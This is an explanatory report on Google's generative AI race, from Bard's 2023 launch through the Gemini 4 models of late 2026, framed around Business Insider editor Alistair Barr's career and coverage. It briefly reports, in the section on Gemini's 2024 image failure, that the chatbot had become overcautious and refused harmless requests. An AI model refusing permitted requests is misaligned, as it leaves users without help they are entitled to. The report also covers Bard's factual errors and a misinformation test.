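# Google's generative AI race from Bard to Gemini, as covered by Alistair Barr of Business Insider

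## Who Alistair Barr is and what he was covering

Google's generative AI race is the company's effort to catch up with ChatGPT, the chatbot that the start-up OpenAI released on November 30, 2022. A chatbot lets people converse with a large language model, a program that learns from large amounts of text to predict what comes next. Google announced Bard, its first public response to ChatGPT, in February 2023. That April it merged two research groups, DeepMind and Google Brain, into Google DeepMind, which built a family of models named Gemini. The first Gemini models came out in December 2023, and two months later Google renamed Bard Gemini. The race mattered to Google's main business because the company earns most of its money from advertising, and people can ask a chatbot many of the questions they used to type into a search engine.

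Alistair Barr was global technology editor of the news site Business Insider when the race began. Since 2025 he has also written its weekly newsletter Tech Memo.

### Barr's career

Barr is from Great Britain and began his career covering finance. He started at the magazine Kiplinger's Personal Finance and then worked for Bloomberg News, from 1998 to 2003 according to Adweek's *USA Today Adds Alistair Barr*. At Bloomberg he covered European hedge funds, share markets and the consolidation of stock exchanges, according to *USAToday hires tech reporter Barr* (Roush, 2013) on Talking Biz News, a business journalism site. From 2004 he covered hedge funds, banking and insurance for MarketWatch, a financial news site. His series "Who Are The Short Sellers?" won a Gerald Loeb Award, a leading American prize for business journalism (MarketWatch, 2007). Short sellers borrow shares and sell them, hoping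 to buy them back later at a lower price.

He began covering technology at Reuters, where he spent two years reporting from San Francisco on Amazon, eBay, PayPal and Groupon. He was a finalist for a prize in 2013 for his scoops on Facebook's IPO. That August he moved to USA Today, whose editor, David Callaway, had been editor-in-chief of MarketWatch when Barr won the Loeb.

Barr began covering Google six months later. In a staff announcement published in *WSJ hires Barr from USA Today to cover Google* (Roush, 2014), The Wall Street Journal's technology editor, Jonathan Krim, said the company had grown too large for one reporter to follow and that Barr would join Rolfe Winkler in covering it. Barr stayed on the beat until early 2016, when Bloomberg hired him back as an editor in San Francisco, according to a staff memo that Talking Biz News reproduced. He later led Bloomberg's Big Tech team,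 managing the reporters who covered Apple, Amazon and Google.

He still wrote occasionally. Fortune's author page, *Alistair Barr*, lists four Bloomberg stories under his name from 2019 to 2021. One, written with Gerrit De Vynck in March 2019, was about Google's dominance of search and its trade in branded keywords, which are companies' own names used as search terms. Advertisers can bid to appear beside these names, so a company may end up paying for an ad to reach people who were already looking for it.

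Business Insider, then called Insider, hired Barr as deputy tech editor in May 2021 (Roush, 2021). It promoted him to global technology editor on March 8, 2022, nearly nine months before ChatGPT's release (Roush, 2022). On April 30, 2025, Roush (2025) reported that Barr would start a tech newsletter.

### What can count as evidence of his views

This account of Barr's work rests on other publications' descriptions of it, and not on a reading of the articles themselves. The descriptions of his career establish the following:

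- his employers and job titles, with dates that are exact for most moves since 2013;
- two years or so of reporting on Google for The Wall Street Journal, and a later period managing Bloomberg reporters who covered the company;
- a shared byline on the 2019 article about Google's search advertising;
- his post as Business Insider's global technology editor when ChatGPT appeared, and the start of his newsletter in spring 2025.

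None of these notices gives Barr's opinion of Bard, Gemini or the future of search. Any such opinion would have to be found in his journalism, where the kind of text matters.

Barr reported the articles that carry his byline and answers for them. They can show what he had found out by a given date, whom he had spoken to and which facts he put first. They are weaker evidence of what he believed, because news reporters conventionally leave out their own judgment. If an analyst in a story calls Google slow, that is the analyst's opinion. Headlines are weaker evidence still, since editors often write them. The 2019 headline, which described companies as "at Mercy of the Tech Giant", indicates the story's angle but not much about either of its two reporters.

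Articles that colleagues wrote while Barr was an editor are even weaker evidence of his own work. An editor may commission a story, press the reporter on sources and rewrite the opening, or may never see it before it runs. For example, Thomas Maxwell and Hugh Langley wrote Business Insider's February 2023 report on a leaked memo asking Google staff to test Bard, and the byline doesn't show what part, if any, Barr played.

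As global technology editor, Barr did not necessarily handle Insider's Google stories. In the memo promoting him, which Talking Biz News published, his superior Matt Turner praised the coverage of Amazon, Meta and "the gig economy companies" under Barr's leadership, adding "and more" but not naming Google. According to a later Bloomberg memo, also on Talking Biz News, another Insider editor, Graham Starr, had led a ten-person team covering Amazon, Meta and Google's parent company, Alphabet. Starr's departure for Bloomberg, which Roush (2022) reported that July in *Bloomberg hires Starr to be global business editor*, came before ChatGPT, so his role does not settle who edited the Bard stories.

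In a newsletter column, by contrast, Barr writes in his own name and may argue, predict or change his mind, so his columns are the best evidence of what he thought. But each column is evidence only of what he thought when he wrote it. The newsletter began more than two years after Google announced Bard, so a column from 2025 doesn't show how he saw the launch in February 2023 unless he says so there. Columnists also pass on other people's arguments, which someone summarizing a column can easily mistake for the columnist's own.

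*Recent news*, the press page of internet infrastructure company Cloudflare, lists an April 7, 2026 Business Insider story about shielding websites from AI bots. The listing gives a headline and date but no byline, so identifying the author requires a second source.

### How a language model answers a question

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given some text, it calculates a probability for every token that might come next. After "the capital of France is", a good model gives "Paris" a high probability and "cheese" a very low one. Written out, the probability of a whole passage is a product of such steps:

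P(passage) = P(first token) × P(second token, given the first) × P(third token, given the first two) × …

The model gets these probabilities from training. Engineers run it over an enormous collection of text, and at each point a procedure compares the model's prediction with the actual next token. The procedure then slightly adjusts the model's parameters, the internal numbers that determine its output, to make that token more probable. After enough repetitions, the model has learned grammar, many facts and the usual structure of an explanation or a recipe. To write, it picks a token, adds it to the text and calculates the probabilities again. Further training on examples or ratings from people enables it to hold a conversation.

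The basic procedure does not check whether a statement is true, so it can produce a false sentence that resembles many true ones just as fluently as a true one. In the first days after the launch, Axios' *How ChatGPT could disrupt the business of search* (2022) warned that ChatGPT did not reveal where its information came from and could be "confidently wrong".

A traditional search engine links to web pages instead of writing a reply. Programs called crawlers fetch the pages, the engine indexes their contents, and when someone types a query, it ranks the pages that seem relevant and returns links. Google's crawlers had taken in more than a billion pages by June 2000, according to the London Review of Books (2025). Opening a page and judging it is more work than reading a chatbot's reply, but the searcher can see the source.

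### How a search ad earns money

Search advertising means ads beside or above the search results, for which the advertiser usually pays only when someone clicks. A sale goes roughly like this:

1. An advertiser, say a shop that sells running shoes, chooses the search terms it cares about and states the most it will pay for a click.
2. Someone searches for "best running shoes". Google finds the advertisers whose terms match and holds an automatic auction among them, in a fraction of a second.
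3. Google ranks the ads by the bids and by its estimate of how likely people are to click on each one, along with other measures of quality.
4. The winning ads appear on the results page. At this point nobody has paid anything.
5. The searcher clicks on an ad and lands on the shop's site. Google charges the shop for the click, and the shop hopes to make the money back on a sale.

A simplified auction with invented numbers shows why clicks matter. Shop A bids $4 a click and Google expects 2 clicks for every 100 times the ad appears, so each appearance is worth 8 cents to Google. Shop B bids $3 but Google expects 5 clicks per 100, so each appearance is worth 15 cents and Shop B takes the top place. Shop B pays just enough to match Shop A's 8 cents per appearance, rather than its full bid. That is 8 cents divided by 5 percent, or $1.60 a click.

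Google's revenue from a batch of searches is therefore the number of searches times the ad clicks per search times the average price per click. The industry calls revenue per given number of searches monetization. If 1,000 searches bring 40 ad clicks at $1.60 each, Google earns $64. If the clicks fall to 25 at the same price, it earns $40, even though people are searching as much as before. But advertisers may bid more per click if the remaining clicks come from people who are more likely to buy.

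These small sums add up to one of the largest businesses in the world. Google's search business brought in $149 billion in 2021, more than half of the company's revenue, according to Axios. In the summer of 2023, *Inside Google's scramble to reinvent its $160 billion search business* (Kahn, 2023) described Google's problem as how to compete in chatbots without destroying that business.

### Why a direct answer might remove the click

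The Axios article compared ChatGPT and Google search on one request, a recipe for chocolate chip cookies. ChatGPT returned a short, clear recipe, while Google returned links to long blog posts that the reader had to scroll through to find one. These blogs exist largely because of search traffic, and a reader who already has the recipe has no reason to visit them.

An ad can lose its click in the same way. Someone comparing running shoes on a results page sees a shop's ad while deciding where to go next. If a chatbot recommends a suitable pair and explains why, that person may never need to choose a site to visit. And if the chatbot belongs to another company, Google doesn't run the ad auction.

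Later measurements support part of this. *Towards an Agent-First Web*, a 2026 paper on how AI systems use websites, cites a finding by the search analytics firm SISTRIX that the share of searchers clicking on the top link fell from 27 to 11 percent where AI features accompany the results. The paper treats this as a break in the bargain between search engines and publishers. But the figure covers ordinary results, whose owners don't pay Google for clicks. It shows that people visit fewer websites once they have an answer, but not what happens to the ads. Google could lose many clicks on questions about historical dates without losing much revenue, because such questions seldom attract advertisers. Searches for insurance or a hotel do attract them, so losing those clicks could cost Google more.

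Dexter Thillien, a technology analyst at the Economist Intelligence Unit, argued in Fortune (2023) that ChatGPT did not pose a serious risk to Google's search business because its answers were too inaccurate and out of date, and its queries too expensive to run. These objections applied to ChatGPT as it was then, and all of them could weaken as the models improved.

Microsoft, OpenAI's partner since 2019, faced a much easier choice because it had little search advertising to lose if chat cut into that business. Fortune (2023) pointed out that its search engine, Bing, ran a distant second to Google in many markets and made up a fraction of Microsoft's business. Amy Hood, Microsoft's finance chief, told investment analysts that a smaller player in a category was free to experiment and learn from its users.

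### Google's position in November 2022

Google already had a language model built for conversation. In January 2020, Google Brain researchers had presented Meena, a chatbot trained on 40 billion words. Meena grew into LaMDA, short for Language Model for Dialogue Applications, which Google unveiled at its developer conference in May 2021. The largest version had 137 billion parameters and was trained on 1.56 trillion words of documents and dialogue. Google then trained it further on responses that people had labeled for whether they were sensible, interesting and safe. LaMDA could also use outside tools, including a calculator and a translation system, which helped with questions that a pure text predictor tends to get wrong.

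Most people who had heard of LaMDA knew of it because Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer, said publicly in June 2022 that the model had become sentient. Google and most of the scientists who commented rejected the claim, and Google fired Lemoine in July.

The public had little access to LaMDA. In August 2022, Google began letting people in the United States sign up for AI Test Kitchen, an app that offered a few limited demonstrations of LaMDA but no open-ended chat. That December, Google's leaders told employees that LaMDA's abilities were similar to ChatGPT's and that they had held it back because it might spread false information.

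OpenAI had released ChatGPT on the web on November 30, and more than a million people signed up within five days. Google kept LaMDA internal during that time.

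## The launch of Bard in 2023

### Why Google had held LaMDA back

At a company-wide meeting in early December 2022, Google employees asked whether the company had missed an opportunity with LaMDA. Jeff Dean, the longtime head of its AI division, answered that Google was moving more cautiously than a small start-up because it faced much more "reputational risk", according to a CNBC report that Newsio (2022) reproduced. Dean said language models "can make stuff up" and might tell people that elephants lay the largest eggs of any animal. He considered factual accuracy especially important for anything resembling search.

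Sundar Pichai, chief executive of Google and its parent company, Alphabet, later gave a more serious example. In a Bloomberg interview that Fortune (2023) quoted, he said that people ask Google how much Tylenol to give a three-year-old and that "there's no room to get that wrong."

Google was cautious about releasing generative AI even before ChatGPT came out. *Google’s scramble to catch up to ChatGPT may be the tech battle* (O'Brien, 2023) reports that four weeks before ChatGPT's release, Zoubin Ghahramani, a Google vice president of research, told the Associated Press that it would not be responsible to let people produce material "en masse without any controls". Google had also judged Meena, LaMDA's forerunner, too risky to release, three people told The New York Times for an article that Communications Today reprinted as *In AI race, Microsoft and Google choose speed over caution*.

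Critics suspected that Google was also protecting its revenue. Kevin Roose, a New York Times columnist, argued this in *Google CEO Sundar Pichai on AI, Bard and ChatGPT* (2023), an episode of Hard Fork, the podcast he hosts with Casey Newton. He called Google's position an "innovator's dilemma", the business scholar Clayton Christensen's term for an established company's trouble with a new technology that could eat into its profitable business. Newton granted that the safety concerns were real, but added that a company has good reason to hold back its technology as long as nobody else has released anything similar. Some of Google's own researchers had wanted to move faster. According to Hummel's *The Dangers Of Google’s A.I. Caution*, Daniel De Freitas and Noam Shazeer urged the company to advance its chatbot technology, but executives did not take their advice.

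Roose asked Pichai how much of the delay had been about safety and how much about the product. "It's tough to say", Pichai replied, then talked about the work of turning a technology into something people want.

Both explanations have some support. Language models were still making things up in December, yet Google's leaders began rushing to release them within weeks of ChatGPT's launch, so the leaders' caution must have depended partly on what competitors were doing. This does not prove that they had held LaMDA back to protect advertising, a motive critics infer from Google's incentives. The two motives also overlap, because people who stop trusting Google's answers will probably search less and click on fewer ads.

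### The "code red"

Later in December, The New York Times reported that Google's management saw ChatGPT as a "code red" for the search business. Pichai had upended executive meetings to prioritize a response, according to SiliconANGLE's summary, *Report says Google is panicking over threat posed by OpenAI's chatbot* (2022). Google had told its research and safety teams to focus on new prototypes and products ahead of a conference in May. It was also considering giving early versions to a limited number of users under looser safety standards, with a warning that the models might produce false or offensive statements.

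Kent Walker, Google's top lawyer, told a council of research and safety executives to fast-track AI projects, according to the Times article that Communications Today reprinted. As Newton understood it, many Google employees now needed to meet an AI-related goal to get a promotion or bonus.

Jen Gennai, who led the group responsible for upholding Google's AI principles, told her staff in December that they might have to compromise. Google scores products on their readiness for release, and they still had to reach 100 percent in categories such as child safety. But Gennai said 80 or 85 percent might be enough for "fairness", Google's term for reducing bias, according to a Bloomberg investigation reprinted in Insurance Journal as *Google’s Rush to Win in AI Led to Ethical Lapses, Employees Say* (2023).

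When Newton asked about the code red in the Hard Fork interview, released on March 31, 2023, Pichai laughed and said he had not issued one. He said other people had probably sent emails saying there was a code red, and that he was asking teams to move with urgency. His denial covers only his own part, so it is compatible with Bloomberg's account, which attributes the decree to "senior leadership" without naming him.

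### The announcement and the telescope error

Pichai (2023), in *An important next step on our AI journey*, announced Bard on February 6. Google opened it that day to "trusted testers" and promised wider access within weeks. Bard ran on a small version of LaMDA that needed much less computing power, so Google could offer it to more people. Pichai said Bard would draw on the web for "fresh, high-quality responses", and suggested using it to explain the James Webb Space Telescope's discoveries to a nine-year-old or to learn about the best strikers in football.

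A short animation showed a user asking Bard which new discoveries from the Webb telescope to tell a nine-year-old about. One of Bard's suggestions wrongly credited the telescope, which launched in 2021, with the "very first pictures of a planet outside of our own solar system". *A robot's $100 billion error* (Bove, 2023) explained that the European Southern Observatory's Very Large Telescope in Chile took the first such picture in 2004, and that astronomers confirmed the following year that the object was a planet.

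Bard's sentence was close to a true one. In September 2022, NASA published a post headed "NASA's Webb Takes Its First-Ever Direct Image of Distant World", about Webb's first image of an exoplanet, a planet outside the solar system (NASA, 2022). The post also mentioned earlier exoplanet images from the Hubble Space Telescope. A model that learns which words tend to follow one another could easily turn "Webb's first picture of an exoplanet" into "the first picture of an exoplanet", but this is only a guess at how Bard made the mistake.

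People made similar mistakes. In correcting Bard, Payload's *BardAI Incorrectly Answers JWST Question* said that nobody had imaged the planet HIP 65426 b before Webb. According to NASA's post, astronomers discovered the planet in 2017 with the Very Large Telescope and took images of it then.

Reuters was the first news organization to point out the mistake, on February 8, shortly before Google presented its AI plans for search at an event in Paris. A Google spokesperson said the error showed "the importance of a rigorous testing process", which the company was starting that week with its trusted testers.

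### How far the error explains the fall in Alphabet's shares

That Wednesday, Alphabet's market value, the total price of its shares, fell by about $100 billion, according to Coulter and Bensinger in *Alphabet shares dive after Google AI chatbot Bard flubs answer in ad*. The shares fell as much as 9 percent during the day and closed down 7.68 percent at $99.37, a price given in *Did the Market Overreact to Google’s Bard AI Presentation?*

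The error probably set off the selling, but it is a poor explanation for the size of the fall, because Google could correct the advertisement at almost no cost. To matter this much, the mistake had to change what investors expected of the search business, and they had other reasons to worry about search.

On Tuesday, Microsoft had announced that it was building ChatGPT's technology into Bing, and that some of the public could already use it. Microsoft's shares rose 4.2 percent that day, according to BNN Bloomberg (2023). Alphabet's shares peaked at $108.18 the same day, which suggests that investors were waiting to see how Google would respond.

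Google's presentation in Paris did not explain how or when Bard would become part of its main search engine. Gil Luria, an analyst at the investment firm D.A. Davidson, told Reuters that Google was scrambling to catch up in search, had rushed its announcement and had embarrassed itself with a wrong answer as a result.

The error and the presentation became news within hours of each other, so one day's share prices cannot show how much each contributed. The shares fell again on Thursday, to $95.01, for a two-day loss of almost 12 percent. Everyone following the story knew about the telescope error by then, so the further selling suggests a wider worry about Google's position, although investors can take more than a day to react to a single piece of news. BNN Bloomberg noted that the shares had fallen only 2.8 percent the day after Alphabet's latest earnings missed analysts' estimates.

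Microsoft's demonstration contained errors too. *Can ChatGPT-like Generative Models Guarantee Factual Accuracy?* (2023) documented that the new Bing recommended a rock singer as a top poet, invented dates of birth and death, and made up a summary of financial reports. These errors don't seem to have hurt Microsoft's share price, which is some evidence that factual errors alone don't sink share prices. The evidence is limited because Bing's mistakes drew less scrutiny, many investors may not have known about them, and Microsoft had much less search revenue to lose.

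### "Bard is not search"

Google's employees were also unhappy about the launch. At a staff meeting on March 2, one called the demonstration "demoralizing" and asked what had happened. Another asked why Google would apply language models to search first, when the models were good at sounding human but bad at sticking to facts. Jack Krawczyk, Bard's product lead, replied, "I just want to be very clear: Bard is not search." He called it "a collaborative A.I. service" and a creative companion, but admitted that Google couldn't stop people from using it like search, according to CNBC reporting cited in *Google’s head of ChatGPT rival Bard reassures employees* (Mollman, 2023).

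That description suited a product that got facts wrong, since a bad party idea does less harm than a wrong dose of medicine. But it didn't match the February 6 announcement, which had promised high-quality information from the web and used factual questions as examples. Even creative requests overlapped with search. Pichai told Hard Fork that he had asked the chatbot what to do for his father's 80th birthday, and that it suggested a scrapbook. Newton pointed out that people could also have typed that question into Google.

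### Staff warnings and the risk assessment

A week after the Paris event, Pichai asked Google's employees to spend two to four hours testing Bard. One tester found that Bard regularly gave advice on landing a plane that would lead to a crash, and another that its answers about scuba diving could cause serious injury or death, according to the Bloomberg investigation in Insurance Journal. In February an employee wrote on an internal message group, "Bard is worse than useless: please do not launch." Nearly 7,000 people viewed the note.

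In the first week of April 2023, The New York Times reported what had happened to Google's formal review of Bard. In March, two reviewers on Gennai's team had submitted a risk evaluation that recommended blocking the release. Two people familiar with the process told the newspaper that Gennai then removed the recommendation and played down the severity of the risks. About two weeks later, Bloomberg published an investigation based on internal documents and interviews with 18 current and former employees. Its sources said that Gennai had overruled the evaluation.

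Gennai disputed this. She told the Times that because Bard was an experiment, the reviewers were not supposed to say whether to proceed. She also said that she had corrected inaccurate assumptions and "actually added more risks and harms". She told Bloomberg that the decision was not hers alone. She had passed the analysis to senior leaders in product, research and business, who approved a limited experimental launch with stronger safeguards and disclaimers. Google said that responsible AI remained a top priority. Some employees told Bloomberg that the company had done enough safety checks and that Bard was safer than its competitors.

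Both sides agree that the reviewers thought Bard was not ready, that Gennai changed their document, and that senior leaders went ahead with the launch. They disagree about whether it was the reviewers' role to recommend a delay, and about whether her changes made the risks look smaller or larger. Comparing the two versions of the document could settle the second point, but both news reports are based on what people said about the edits.

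### Limited release and early tests

Google opened Bard to some members of the public on March 21, through a waiting list in the United States and Britain. It labeled the chatbot an experiment, warned that it could be inaccurate or offensive, and put a "Google It" button below the answers. The response was lukewarm. Pichai compared the launch to entering "a souped-up Civic" in a race with more powerful cars, and promised to move Bard to more capable models soon. In February, he had emphasized that starting with a small model saved computing power. He now said that Google wanted to be sure it could handle a stronger model before releasing one, though both reasons may have been true.

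Once outsiders could test Bard, NewsGuard, which rates the reliability of news sites, asked it in simple words to write about each of 100 false narratives already circulating online. Bard produced misleading essays on about 76 and debunked the rest, according to a Bloomberg report in BusinessLIVE. When asked to write about the "great reset" conspiracy theory as if it were the owner of a far-right website, Bard generated 13 paragraphs, including the false claim that Covid-19 vaccines contain microchips.

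The test measured how readily Bard helped someone who wanted misinformation, not how often it misled people who asked ordinary questions. Although 76 out of 100 was a poor result, Bard debunked a higher share of the narratives than OpenAI's chatbots had in NewsGuard's earlier research.

*Chatbots put to the test in math and logic problems* (2023) compared Bard with ChatGPT running on GPT-3.5 and on the newer GPT-4. Each chatbot was given 15 "original" and 15 "published" problems, three times each. On the published problems, Bard answered correctly in 36 of 45 attempts, or 80 percent, compared with 62 percent for GPT-4 and 42 percent for GPT-3.5. On the original problems, Bard and GPT-3.5 each got all three attempts right on only five of the 15. Bard could use Google's search engine while the ChatGPT versions had no internet access, so its lead on the published problems may have come from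 finding the answers online.

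## Google DeepMind and the Gemini models

When Google opened Bard to the public in March 2023, the chatbot ran on a small model, and the researchers who could build a better one were split between two groups, DeepMind and Google Brain. DeepMind, a London lab Google bought in 2014, had produced AlphaGo, which beat the best human players of the board game Go, and AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. Google Brain belonged to Google Research, the division that invented the transformer, the model design behind both Bard and ChatGPT.

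### The April 2023 merger

On April 20, 2023, Pichai merged the two groups into Google DeepMind. He told employees that a single team backed by Google's computing resources would "significantly accelerate our progress in AI", according to the company's announcement, Pichai and Hassabis' *Google DeepMind*. In *Announcing Google DeepMind* (2023), Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's co-founder and chief executive, similarly explained the merger to his staff by saying they needed to work faster and simplify how they made decisions.

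Hassabis gained the most, becoming chief executive of the merged unit and taking charge of Google's most capable AI systems. Jeff Dean, who had led Google's AI research, became chief scientist, which Pichai called an "elevated role". His first task was to lead work on a series of multimodal models, which handle images and sound as well as text. But two people familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that Dean was leaving management and would no longer oversee large teams, as Alba and Love reported in *Playing catch up in A.I., Google merges its DeepMind and Brain* (2023). James Manyika, another senior executive, took over what remained of Google Research. Koray Kavukcuoglu, a longtime DeepMind researcher, was chosen to lead a new scientific board.

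Hassabis later emphasized computing power more. He told Fortune in an interview that Google "didn't have enough compute" for two projects at the leading edge of AI, as Lichtenberg described in *Google Gemini boss describes working with founders Larry Page and Sergey Brin* (2026).

### Gemini 1.0 and the image failure

Google released Gemini 1.0 in December 2023, less than eight months after the merger. Google reported that Ultra, the largest version, scored 90.0 percent on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, compared with 86.4 percent for OpenAI's GPT-4. But Google used a more elaborate prompting method for Ultra, and GPT-4 scored higher when both models received five worked examples first.

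On February 8, 2024, Google renamed the Bard chatbot Gemini and began selling subscriptions to a version that ran on Ultra. The shared name has caused some confusion. Google launched the Gemini models in December 2023, but Quartz describes that launch as that of a "renamed AI chatbot".

Within weeks of being renamed, the chatbot produced racially inaccurate pictures of historical figures, including Nazi soldiers of various races. Google explained that it had tuned the image generator to show a range of people but had not allowed for requests where this was plainly wrong. The model had also become too cautious and refused some harmless requests. Google stopped it from making pictures of people, and Pichai told staff that the episode was "completely unacceptable", according to Kantrowitz's *How Google Pulled Off Its Stunning, Rapid-Fire AI Turnaround* (2025).

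*Google, the sleeping giant in global AI race, now 'fully awake'* (Bergen and Purnell, 2025) counts this failure among the "bumps" of the 2023 merger. That is only partly fair. Google DeepMind had built the underlying image model, but the chatbot team still belonged to the Search and advertising division, so Hassabis did not control the whole product.

### Business Insider's judgment in 2024

Business Insider saw the image failure as a sign of a wider decline. According to the site's newsletter, *Google is starting to feel like any other business* (2024), its reporters Hugh Langley and Lara O'Reilly wrote that bureaucracy, fear of risk and deference to Wall Street had become normal at Google. A senior employee told them the affair was "a PR nightmare".

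Langley and O'Reilly wrote that talk of Google's passage "from vanguard to dinosaur" was nothing new, so they were describing Google's reputation as much as giving their own verdict. Their evidence for the complaint about bureaucracy was a 2023 staff survey, in which 45 percent of respondents said bureaucracy slowed their work, though more than three-quarters were proud to work at Google. The reporters thought the best comparison was IBM, still big but no longer dominant, but acknowledged that Microsoft had recovered from a similar slump.

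The newsletter predicted that Google might find a comeback harder than Meta or Microsoft had. It also mentioned a piece by Alistair Barr about a theory that Google had sabotaged Gemini to slow the adoption of generative AI. It called the theory "wild" but did not report Barr's opinion of it.

### The chatbot team moves in October 2024

In April 2024, Pichai announced that the teams building models in Google Research would join Google DeepMind, a change he explained in *Building for our AI future*.

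That October Pichai also moved the Gemini app team to Google DeepMind from Knowledge & Information, the division that includes Search, advertising, Maps and shopping. He said the move would "improve feedback loops" and get new models into the app faster, according to 9to5Google's *Google announces big reorg*. He also expected it to make post-training, the further training that prepares a model for conversation, more efficient. Engineers learn from a chatbot's users where a model fails, and those who could fix it would now work in the same organization as the people running the app.

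Hassabis gained a consumer product as well as the models. Prabhakar Raghavan, who had run Knowledge & Information, left the division to become Google's chief technologist, a role Pichai described as providing technical direction and leadership. Nick Fox, a longtime Google executive, took over the division, which no longer included the chatbot. The teams working on the older voice assistant, Google Assistant, for phones and home devices moved to the Pixel and Android division, which left Google's two assistants further apart within the company.

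### Gemini reaches the top in 2025

Gemini 2.5 Pro, released in March 2025, debuted in first place on LMArena. Visitors to that site type a request, read answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one, and the site converts the votes into ratings similar to those used in chess. The ratings measure which answers people prefer, and people can prefer a wrong answer if it is well written.

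Bergen and Purnell reported that when Gemini 3 Pro came out in November 2025, it led both LMArena and Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions written by experts. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had told colleagues to expect "rough" vibes for a while, according to Kantrowitz.

Late that year OpenAI declared its own "code red", three years after Google's. Nolan (2026), in *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling*, attributes the declaration to Gemini's test results and fast-growing audience. ChatGPT was still ahead with the public, however. Its app had 93 million downloads a month as of October, compared with 73 million for Gemini's, according to Bergen and Purnell.

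A third ranking, the Intelligence Index from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, showed a closer race. It combines tests of coding, science, general knowledge and office work into one score. In January 2026, Gemini 3 Pro scored two points below OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and one below Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, according to The Decoder's *New Artificial Analysis benchmark shows OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google*. Google took the lead in February with Gemini 3.1 Pro, which cost less than half as much to run as its rivals, The Decoder reported in *Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tops Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index*.

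### The missing Gemini 3.5 Pro

On May 22, 2026, The Philadelphia Inquirer ran a New York Times article titled *How Google is starting to win the AI race*. The number of regular Gemini chatbot users had more than doubled in a year, to 900 million. At its developer conference that month, Google promised to release Gemini 3.5 Pro in June.

It missed that date and another in mid-July, and still had not released the model in September. Google kept releasing Flash models, its smaller, faster and cheaper line, and dropped several candidates for 3.5 Pro because they did not improve enough on Flash, according to Wall Street Journal reporting cited in Shao's *Google shipped four Gemini Flash models in 106 days* (2026). By early September, Google's best model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, ranked tenth on the Intelligence Index.

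Three DeepMind engineers told Nolan that Google had failed to prioritize coding. One traced the mistake to the summer of 2025, when the company was focused on protecting its search traffic and beating OpenAI at chat. Meanwhile, rivals were working on agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks, such as changing a large program, with little supervision. A Google spokesperson acknowledged that the company needed to improve in both coding and agents.

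Google was also losing people. In one week in June, Noam Shazeer left for OpenAI and John Jumper left for Anthropic. Shazeer was a leader of the Gemini project and had urged Google years earlier to move faster on chatbots. Jumper had shared a Nobel Prize with Hassabis for AlphaFold. Employees who spoke to Nolan blamed departures on rivals' pay offers, frustration at being behind, and exhaustion. One engineer described working 60-hour weeks for a long time.

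### Hassabis gives up daily control

On August 5, 2026, Hassabis handed the running of Google DeepMind to Kavukcuoglu. Hassabis became the unit's chair and Alphabet's chief scientist, and continued to lead Isomorphic Labs, Alphabet's drug discovery company. Kavukcuoglu took control of the Gemini models, the chatbot and frontier research. He reported to Pichai as a senior vice president and did not receive the title of chief executive.

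Dean left Google altogether. According to Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside*, he and three other prominent engineers, Sanjay Ghemawat, Oriol Vinyals and Quoc Le, started a research company called Discovery Loop, in which Google is investing.

In the memos published as *The next chapter of our AI momentum*, Pichai said Hassabis would be able to give his full attention to artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI with the full range of human mental abilities. Hassabis wrote that he wanted "time and space to focus on the big picture". Pichai also said Google had to work faster and concentrate on the areas where it needed to improve.

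Three engineers in London told Nolan that the lab was losing independence and that power was moving to Google's headquarters in Mountain View, California, where Kavukcuoglu works. One said that reporting lines had been shifting away from Hassabis for some time. A Google spokesperson disputed this, saying that the lab would keep its own leadership and freedom in research, and that Hassabis and much of the leadership would stay in London. Both accounts could be accurate, because the lab can choose its own research while Pichai has more direct control over its products.

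Jungco (2026) reports in *Google Overhauls AI Leadership as Hassabis Steps Aside, Dean Leaves* that Business Insider treated the change as a division of labor, with Hassabis free to do research and Kavukcuoglu turning the lab's work into products. Business Insider also argued that Google had struggled to keep pace in AI coding. That claim was well supported, since Google's spokesperson had conceded it. Jungco does not name the Business Insider writer, so neither opinion can be credited to Barr.

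### Gemini 4

Google became competitive again eight weeks later, on September 30, when it gave selected users Gemini 4 Argon. The model matched OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on the Intelligence Index, according to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026). Argon was also unusually likely to decline to answer when it lacked the answer. Its hallucination rate, which measures how often a model guesses wrongly in such cases, was 15 percent, compared with 51 percent for Astra. But Argon answered only 50 percent of the questions correctly, compared with 63 percent for Astra.

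Gemini 4 Carbon took first place on October 28, as Artificial Analysis reported in *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026). It came second, three points behind Claude Opus 5.5, on the firm's separate index of coding agents, the field where Google had been weakest. The public could not use the model until November 10, when Kavukcuoglu announced its release in *Gemini 4 Carbon is now available* (2026).

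Gemini 4 Neon followed on November 18. It ranked third overall, behind OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, but scored 59 on coding agents, one point above both Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5. Constantin (2026) reports in *'3x the speed and 60% of the cost'* that Neon cost about half as much per task as Opus and less than half as much as Fable.

The table gives the position of Google's leading or newest model on the Intelligence Index at each date.

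| Date in 2026 | Model | Place | Score | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | Gemini 3 Pro | Third | 48 | The Decoder |
| February | Gemini 3.1 Pro | First | 57 | The Decoder |
| Early September | Gemini 3.8 Flash | Tenth | – | Shao |
| September 30 | Gemini 4 Argon | Level with GPT-6 Astra | 53 | Artificial Analysis |
| October 28 | Gemini 4 Carbon | First | 59 | Artificial Analysis |
| November 18 | Gemini 4 Neon | Third | 61 | Constantin |

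The rankings are more informative than the scores, because Artificial Analysis makes the index harder from time to time. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 57 in February and 30 on the version in use in September. Argon's score fell from 53 to 50 when the firm introduced another version in late October.

### Did reorganization cause the recovery?

Kantrowitz, who writes the newsletter Big Technology, argued in November 2025 that centralizing Google DeepMind had done more than anything else to turn Google around. Product divisions used to have a great deal of power over their own direction. Pichai transferred some of it to the lab, which would get the models right first and then supply them to Search, Cloud and Gmail. A source at a rival lab said that Google made decisions faster as a result, and a Google employee said that hundreds of engineers had moved from Search to Google DeepMind.

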